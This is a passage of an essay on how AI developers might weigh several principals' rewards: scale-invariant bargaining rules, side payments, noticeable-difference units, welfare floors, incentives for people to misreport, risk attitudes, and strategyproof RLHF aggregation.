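Averaging over the two readings does not work, because the result still depends on the choice of unit. Suppose a developer who maximises a sum thinks the principals' stakes are probably equal, but leaves a 1% chance that principal 2's are 100 times larger. Measured against principal 1's stakes, principal 2's expected weight is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99, which is above 1.5, so the sum selects B. Measured against principal 2's stakes, principal 1's expected weight is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.99, and the sum selects C. The first calculation also favours extreme claims, since a principal who claimed a millionfold difference would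 win even if the developer gave the claim a one-in-a-million chance.

When a large reward is the only evidence of large stakes, ignoring its size is a sensible defence. A developer with better evidence can first convert the rewards to a common unit, but must then use a rule in which the conversion does not cancel out. Multiplying principal 2's rewards by 100 does not change which policy maximises the Nash product. Maximising the sum of the converted rewards does take the stakes into account, and selects B. Using the stakes as exponents also works. The product $V_1 \times V_2^{100}$ is highest with about a 97.5% chance of B and a 2.5% chance of C, which principal 2 finds as good as a 99% chance of keeping the job.

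### Money as the common unit

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an online essay, describes Alice and Bob dividing 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for one cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can't pay each other, the Nash product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution both give each of them 50 tokens. Alice's tokens are then worth 50 cents to her, but Bob would pay millions for them. If they can pay each other, Bob takes all the tokens, exchanges them for $1 billion, and gives Alice half.

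The rules are still scale-invariant, but the set of possible agreements has changed. When both sides value money linearly and have enough of it, they can transfer any gain between them dollar for dollar. The Pareto frontier then becomes a straight line, and both rules maximise the total gain in dollars and split it equally.

Suppose chocolate is worth $1 to principal 1 and the job is worth $10,000 to principal 2. With payments, the Nash product selects B, as it should. But if we count gains from each principal's worst outcome, principal 2 must also pay principal 1 $5,000. A commenter on *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* similarly objected that an equal split gives Bob no credit for his better exchange rate. The author replied that the gain depends equally on both people's agreement. An equal split is reasonable between strangers making a deal, but it looks more like extortion when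 one person is trying to keep a job.

Measuring preferences in money also favours the rich. A millionaire might pay $20,000 to avoid a nuisance, while a poor worker may be unable to raise $10,000 to keep a job, so the nuisance counts for more in dollars. The essay acknowledges that people need enough money to express their preferences. It also suggests that principals could compensate each other with weight over later decisions, as in Critch's bets between principals with different beliefs. Differences in wealth would then not matter, but someone would have to choose each principal's initial weight.

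### Counting differences that people notice

Another possible unit is the smallest difference a person can notice. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, develop this idea, which the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested in 1881. They start from an example by R. Duncan Luce. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but enough grains make an obvious difference. A person therefore prefers $x$ to $y$ only if

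$$u_i(x) - u_i(y) > \delta_i,$$

where $\delta_i$ is that person's threshold. Psychologists usually place the threshold at the difference that someone identifies correctly 75% of the time.

Argenziano and Gilboa's main condition is that when a change affects only one person, society must prefer it exactly when that person does, and must be indifferent when that person cannot tell the difference. One noticeable step for anyone is then one noticeable step for society, so everyone's steps count equally. They prove that society must maximise the sum of $u_i/\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the smallest difference in $u_i$ that person $i$ can notice. Multiplying $u_i$ by ten also multiplies $\delta_i$ by ten, so this sum is scale-invariant.

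The unit works well in Argenziano and Gilboa's examples. A disabled driver may notice every extra 100 metres between the car and the door, while other drivers hardly notice them, so the disabled driver should get the nearest space. A poor person notices the loss of $100 more than a rich person does. In other cases the unit favours people with fine perception, whether or not they care more. A wine critic who can distinguish 50 grades of wine would have more say over what a group drinks than someone who can distinguish five. Argenziano and Gilboa accept that the results can be counter-intuitive. Because the method compares only differences, a developer cannot use it to identify who is worst off.

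Reward models already use a unit very close to the noticeable difference. In the Bradley-Terry model, if an annotator prefers X to Y 75% of the time, the gap between their rewards for X and Y is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Adding up rewards fitted separately to each annotator therefore roughly counts noticeable differences, and gives more weight to annotators whose choices are more consistent.

### Explicit weights and minimum returns

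A developer can also set the weights directly. This makes the comparison between principals visible, but biases the result towards whatever the developer thinks important. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, warn that such choices concentrate power in whoever makes them. They add that ordinary training on pooled human feedback already sets weights implicitly, through the selection of annotators.

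The paper also studies minimum returns, which need less precise information. The system maximises a weighted sum of returns while keeping everyone's return at or above a floor. The paper proves that a floor acts as extra weight for the people who would otherwise fall below it and leaves everyone else's weight unchanged. In data from 2,387 people who compared language-model responses, maximising the sum alone left some people worse off than if the model had chosen at random. Floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A small number of people accounted for most of that reduction.

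To protect principal 2's livelihood, the developer could state the floor as a lottery, requiring the policy to be at least as good for principal 2 as a 95% chance of keeping the job. In the three-action example, the Nash product with this floor selects 87.5% B and 12.5% C. The floor has no units, so the rule remains scale-invariant. The developer has to know that a job is at stake but doesn't have to compare its value with that of ice cream.

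### Misreporting that survives a change of unit

Under scale invariance, a principal gains nothing by scaling up its rewards, but it can still gain by exaggerating its fallback. Rules that measure from the worst outcome also give principals a reason to hide how bad that outcome is. When action D gave principal 2 a return of −4, relative utilitarianism selected A and left principal 2 with 0. If principal 2 claims that D is only as bad as A, the rule selects C again and principal 2 gets 0.6. The same lie works under the Nash product if gains are measured from the worst returns.

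The shape of a reward can also matter. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) considers two parties choosing a point between 0 and 1. Party 1 wants 0 and party 2 wants 1. Each party's cost is the squared distance between the chosen point and its favourite, or 1 if they don't agree. The Nash product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution both select the midpoint.

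| Cost reported by party 1 | Nash product selects | Kalai-Smorodinsky selects |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Distance squared (the truth) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Distance to the fourth power | 0.60 | 0.62 |

All three reports rank the points in the same order, but party 1 does best by reporting the plain distance. Gupta and colleagues note that developers can also distort a reward this way by accident, for example when they fit it to comparisons or write it by hand to speed up learning.

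Their remedy uses only the direction each party wants to move and the distance to its favourite point, and parties further from their favourites pull harder. The result doesn't depend on the shape of the costs, but it does depend on where the parties say their favourites are. On a line, the method settles at the average of the reported favourites. Suppose there are two parties and party 2 reports 1. If party 1 wants 0.2 but reports 0, the result moves from 0.6 to 0.5, which is closer to what party 1 wants.

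### Why the cautious party gets less

The shape of a utility function expresses an attitude to risk, so a rule that responds to shape also rewards or penalises that attitude. Garrido-Merchán gives a case in which two people divide a pie and get nothing if they fail to agree. The first person's utility for a share $x$ is $x$, so they are neutral about risk. The second person's utility for the rest is $\sqrt{1-x}$, so they would accept a quarter of the pie for certain instead of tossing a coin for all of it.

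The Nash product is $x\sqrt{1-x}$, where $x$ is the first person's share. Its derivative is zero when $2(1-x) = x$, so the first person gets two thirds and the cautious one gets a third. At an equal split, moving one hundredth of the pie to the first person raises their utility by 2%, from 0.50 to 0.51, but lowers the cautious person's by only 1%, from 0.707 to 0.700, so the product rises.

| Rule | Share of the risk-neutral person | Share of the cautious person |
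|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 62% | 38% |
| Nash product | 67% | 33% |
| Relative utilitarianism | 75% | 25% |

The Nash result depends on the curvature of the utility function, which a change of unit doesn't affect. Garrido-Merchán attributes the result to scale invariance and says that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives up this property, but that can't be right because the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also scale-invariant.

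*Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives relative utilitarianism from two conditions on how a bargaining rule should treat risk, plus standard bargaining conditions. This gives relative utilitarianism the best claim to handle risk rationally, yet in this example it gives the cautious person the least. Ignoring the numbers doesn't remove the effect of risk attitudes either. *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (2014) uses only ranked lists of demands, but in its cake-division example one player gets between 34% and 42% and the other gets the rest, much as in the standard solutions. The paper's explanation is that the players' attitudes to risk affect how they rank their demands.

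These examples fit a general result. Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that under both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, a bargainer benefits from a more risk-averse opponent, as long as the possible agreements involve no risk. In 1982, Roth and Uriel Rothblum showed that being more risk-averse can help a bargainer when an agreement might turn out worse than no agreement.

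Measuring utility through lotteries cannot separate need from dislike of risk. This is a problem for one possible defense of the Nash product, that the cautious person is fairly content because a third of the pie is as good to them as a 58% chance of all of it. They may be cautious because they are poor. Someone who needs a slice to get through the day will not gamble with it, and the rule treats them as easily satisfied.

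The cautious person can also gain by pretending to be risk-neutral, which raises their share from a third to a half and their true utility from 0.58 to 0.71. Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that when two people divide one good and may not claim to enjoy risk, each does best by claiming to be risk-neutral, whatever the other says, so they end up with equal shares. That outcome is arguably fairer than the honest one, but the two people's reports reveal nothing about what either of them prefers.

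### Rules that give nobody a reason to lie

People can still gain by lying when their reports are simplified. *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods* (2012) shows that a party can manipulate both the Nash and egalitarian solutions by reporting a false utility function. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) lets people say only whether they want each item, so they can't misstate the scale or shape of their utility function. Even then, a person can raise their utility from 1/2 to 11/20 by giving a Nash bargaining rule a false report.

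A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines what must be given up to guarantee this when several people's comparisons train one policy. Without this guarantee, a single dishonest annotator can make the policy almost worthless. In the paper's example, the annotator disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

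In the worst case, a strategyproof method with $k$ annotators achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average return. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either obey one fixed annotator or always choose between the same two options. Both can give a low average return, because the fixed annotator may want what everyone else dislikes, and the two options may be useless to everyone.

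The bound assumes that annotators can have any preferences and that the policy's options can be arbitrary. Kleine Buening and colleagues do better when the policy can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. They estimate how much each annotator values each feature, then take the median for each feature. This method is approximately strategyproof, and the policy's average reward across annotators approaches the best possible as the number of annotators and the amount of data grow, under further assumptions about the annotators.

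If the estimates are exact and the number of annotators is odd, the median is positive if and only if most annotators want more of the feature. The policy then provides as much of it as possible, however strongly anyone feels. The method therefore amounts to a majority vote on each feature, and multiplying one annotator's rewards by 100 does not change the policy.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach similar rules by a different argument. To prevent exaggeration, they record only which of two answers each person prefers, and they prove that voting on each question separately is strategyproof. Random dictatorship belongs to the same family of rules. They also prove that the resulting total welfare can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible total. The worst case is when a small group cares a great deal about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. If 99 people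 want chocolate and one wants to keep a job, that person loses the job under a majority vote, and loses it 99% of the time under random dictatorship.

Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare in each. This is weak reassurance for someone with a livelihood at stake, because the participants were mostly judging what should happen to other people. And the strength of each preference came from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to that person's choices, so a preference may have looked strong only because the person chose consistently.

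Ordinary training on pooled comparisons is close to random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in their model the trained system serves everyone as well as one that answers each question by copying the choice of a randomly drawn annotator. Annotators whose preferences never vary have no reason to lie, but someone who honestly prefers X only 60% of the time can exaggerate by picking it every time. This widens their reward gap, which is a change of scale that affects the result of pooled training.

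Payments can make a claim about stakes credible, because a false claim then costs money. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than what the item is worth to them. Principal 2 would bid $10,000 for the job, principal 1 would bid $1 for the chocolate, and principal 2 would pay $1 to keep the job, instead of $5,000 under the Nash product. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention several related proposals to pay annotators for honest feedback, but consider such payments impractical in many applications. Auctions also favour the rich, as do other methods that measure stakes in money.
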